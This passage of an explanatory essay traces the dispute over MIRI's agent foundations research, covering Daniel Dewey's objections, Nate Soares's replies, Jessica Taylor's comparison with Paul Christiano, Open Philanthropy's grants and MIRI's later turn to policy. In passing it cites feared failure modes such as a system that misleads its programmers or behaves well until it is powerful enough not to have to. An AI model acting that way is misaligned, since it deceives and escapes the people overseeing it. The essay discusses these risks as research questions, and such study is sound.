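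MIRI was looking for what Dewey called a complete axiomatic description, a set of principles that fully captures some aspect of good reasoning. He could find no case where such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction were the closest precedents, and neither seemed to have been applicable, though two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him AIXI had inspired their work. A neural network that predicts its next input might in theory be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, but Dewey doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail. He gave roughly a 25% chance that MIRI's research would apply to advanced systems, largely because those systems might not resemble the ones he knew.

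Dewey's second objection was that the work had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He considered whether this was only because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. That was apparently why few philosophers had taken up its decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy. But he knew of philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely and thought highly of it, and he had found no comparable group of AI researchers. The 2016 reviewers had also described the papers accurately and sometimes praised them, which he wouldn't have expected if they had merely been put off by the style.

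Dewey was about 75% confident that another approach was more promising. Drawing on Christiano's writing, he proposed training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations. If people did need MIRI's theory, Dewey expected failures in earlier systems to reveal this in time. He admitted that some failures might not show up early. For example, a system might behave well until it was powerful enough not to have to.

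He made two overall estimates of the chance that MIRI's theory, if it reached a high level of maturity, would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. He put the chance at about 20% if people did relatively little other alignment research, and about 10% if they did a reasonable amount, because that research might make the theory unnecessary. He based his advice on the second estimate.

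Both figures assume that the research matures, so neither is the probability that funding MIRI would help. If a funder thought the research had a one in three chance of maturing in time, the chance that it would both mature and help would be about 3%. Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the work, because hardly anyone else would and 10% was high enough to be worth exploring. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that purpose.

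### Soares's replies

Soares called the four steps a decent summary but changed the third. He worried about early design choices that look small but later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero character instead of storing its length. A program that copies text without checking its length can therefore write past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers still exploit such errors.

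The comparison supports his claim that early decisions can be hard to reverse. It is weaker support for theoretical research, because programmers already knew how to store the length of a text. The designers of C needed to better foresee how people would use the language, and a new branch of mathematics would not have helped them do that.

Soares also presented MIRI's case less dramatically than Dewey had. He didn't expect AI code to be free of bugs or provably safe. He thought a design with a serious flaw would most likely not work at all. Another likely result, he thought, was that a careful team would see that its system was misaligned but wouldn't know how to fix it. In that case, the theory would serve more to give the team a way forward than to prevent a surprise.

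On the lack of precedents, Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as searching through possible moves and preferring simple explanations. He thought the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes offered better precedents. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify practical methods, and he hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. But Dewey had asked for axiomatic descriptions of whole AI systems that had helped in practice, and Soares's examples were general tools.

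Dewey then asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. Soares listed several that MIRI had in mind, such as a goal that matches the intended one in a weak system but diverges from it in a strong one, or a system with a reason to mislead its programmers. He didn't match them one by one to research problems. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reproduces a passage in which he says that MIRI expects work on its problems to help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". For example, a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first advanced systems, which would make deception and unstable goals easier to deal with. Basic science often works like this, but a funder can't easily test such a claim because no particular accident would count for or against it.

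### Taylor's account of Christiano and MIRI

In 2017, Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's second agenda, described the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, such as a neural network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted to develop "principled" AI from a theory of good reasoning.

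Taylor found that they both shared Bostrom's worries about the goals and behaviour of highly intelligent systems, and that both expected that fixing each failure separately would not solve the underlying problem.

She described people at MIRI as convinced that training a system to do something doesn't make people less confused about it. A neural network might learn to guess which mathematical claims are true, and so handle logical uncertainty somehow, without its designers understanding the subject any better. If they could write down an ideal version of the reasoning, they would have grounds to trust a system that approximated it, because it would take the steps they would take in its position. People at MIRI found it hard to imagine any other good grounds for trust.

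Christiano suspected that good reasoning is as messy as biology, and that systems usually have to learn it. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field, so they probably wouldn't invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. He thought they should look for a way to build safe systems from whatever methods worked, with little loss of performance, or for a clear reason why this was impossible. Such a reason would show that developers had to coordinate, because safe systems could not compete on their own. He doubted that MIRI's topics were necessary steps. People manage without a complete decision theory, so he thought a machine that serves their short-term preferences might too.

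Taylor thought the two sides were converging on the view that an aligned system would need to acquire rules of reasoning that work even where nobody can check the answers, as when astronomers draw conclusions about distant galaxies. Both sides thought theory could help with this. She was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach but saw a likely way for it to fail, since finding one safe design may be far easier than making every capable design safe.

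The researcher Wei Dai, replying to Taylor, was more pessimistic than either side. He thought safe systems might take more time and money to build, for many ordinary reasons. If so, researchers would find neither a competitive safe design nor a clear proof that none exists.

### Facts, timelines and evidence

Much of this dispute was about facts that nobody could check in 2017. Either a precise theory of rational agency exists or it doesn't, and either trained systems can be made reliably safe without one or they can't. But people also misunderstood what MIRI was claiming. Rice and Manheim found four different arguments for its research:

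| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research helps somewhat, whatever else people do |
| Deconfusion | People need clearer concepts of agency before they can align AI, even if no precise theory results |
| Precise specification | A precise theory would let people build at least one aligned system |
| Prediction | A precise theory would let people predict how any AI system will behave |

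The fourth is much more ambitious than the third because it covers systems that other people built by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, though critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute it to MIRI's researchers. Rice and Manheim add that MIRI's supporters sometimes used several of these arguments or left unclear which one they meant. Dewey's point about neural networks and Solomonoff's method is a strong objection to the prediction argument but a weaker one to a plan to build a new kind of system from the theory.

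That plan takes time, so part of the disagreement was about timelines. Open Philanthropy's advisers most doubted that the theory would be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI could accept that its theory would be hard to apply then and still think it necessary. Dewey said he wasn't sure how far he and MIRI disagreed about whether the theory would apply to the first advanced systems. They disagreed more about the alternatives, because Dewey expected having AI systems learn from people to work reasonably well and MIRI did not. Someone who shared MIRI's view had a reason to pursue the theory even if little time was left.

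They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Before the 2016 review, Soares had estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of Garrabrant's papers good, and a 20% chance for another. Suppose that good research of this kind gets a favourable review 8% of the time, and poor research 1% of the time. Someone who is 50% confident that the research is good should fall only to about 48% after an unfavourable review, because such a review was likely either way, but should rise to about 89% after a favourable one.

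MIRI could reasonably discount the bad reviews if Soares was right about how reviewers treat good work. But a poor research programme could use the same reasoning to dismiss nearly all criticism. MIRI thought reviewers needed long conversations to appreciate its results, but Dewey had years of them and was still not persuaded. One critic wrote that if even he couldn't see the value of the work, MIRI looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group. Soares blamed himself for explaining the work badly, and was surprised by how little Dewey shared MIRI's background assumptions.

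### The grant of 2017 and its successors

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It cited two main reasons. First, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had found no one else with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Second, it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

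The review was the kind of evidence that Dewey had said was missing, and by the arithmetic above it deserved more weight than several unfavourable ones. But it was only one reader's opinion, and a funder that consults enough experts will probably find one who favours almost any project. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research because of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now had a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and the money went to MIRI.

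Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years and lists a grant of $7,703,750 from 2020. A committee set the 2019 sum by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. The four grants for MIRI's work from 2016 to 2020 total about $14.6 million. MIRI had far more money after 2017 than the first review suggested, so lack of funds is unlikely to be the main reason for what happened next.

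### MIRI after 2017

MIRI put most of its new effort into a different project. According to its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would produce systems people could understand from the start. The work involved building software to test ideas, so MIRI could hire engineers as well as its usual "relatively atypical" mathematicians.

The 2018 update also named the purpose of MIRI's research "deconfusion", which it described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, Soares recalled being puzzled at ten that infinity plus eight is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and it no longer puzzled him. He wanted similar clarity about words like "optimization", and admitted that the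 evidence for progress so far was mostly abstract argument.

MIRI wrote in 2018 that none of its researchers expected the new work to end soon. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* reported less concrete progress than expected. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

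This verdict was on the 2017 project, and MIRI's theorists were still producing work on agent foundations. MIRI (2020) named two pieces of this work as its most interesting public research of that year: Garrabrant's "Cartesian Frames", a mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its world, and "Infra-Bayesianism", a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when no available hypothesis is exactly right. But the failed project was based on the same central hope as the agenda, that people could understand intelligence well enough to build it on better foundations. Its failure is some evidence that this is very hard in the time available, even with money and engineers.

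Outsiders had not widely taken up the agenda. Rice and Manheim write that none of the academic disciplines it draws on had embraced or fully evaluated it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the programme in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* "highly speculative", because it requires breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference before it can make AI safer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two papers for its "safety by design" category, under which it discusses agent foundations. Companies have commercial reasons to study the systems they already sell, so this count doesn't show which approach was right, but it does match Dewey's expectation that people working on trained systems would find little use for MIRI's formalisms.

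In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI (2024), explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Yudkowsky and Soares now thought that people shouldn't attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said its remaining hope was an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was warning that without such a halt an "extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". At the start of 2026, its main work was campaigning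 rather than alignment research.

In a footnote to the strategy update, a MIRI staff member named Lisa disagreed with the change. Lisa argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that MIRI should use its experience with agent foundations to help regulators design safety standards. A reader replied to the update that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader thought this was too few to show that the problem was hopeless, since physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption behind it.

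In 2014, MIRI claimed that people need a theory of reasoning to align a very capable system, and that useful work on the theory could start at once. It has largely given up hope of finishing that work in time, but it still believes the theory is necessary, which is a large part of why it now wants governments to stop AI development. The success of systems trained on human feedback doesn't refute that belief, because MIRI always accepted that people could build powerful AI without understanding it. Dewey's 10% estimate hasn't been tested, since it applied only if the theory matured.

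MIRI's supporters and critics may never agree on how to judge the agenda. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion calls the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee thinks the later research push was the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had asked in 2016 whether the research would make AI systems safer, and its influence on discussions of agency doesn't show that it did.
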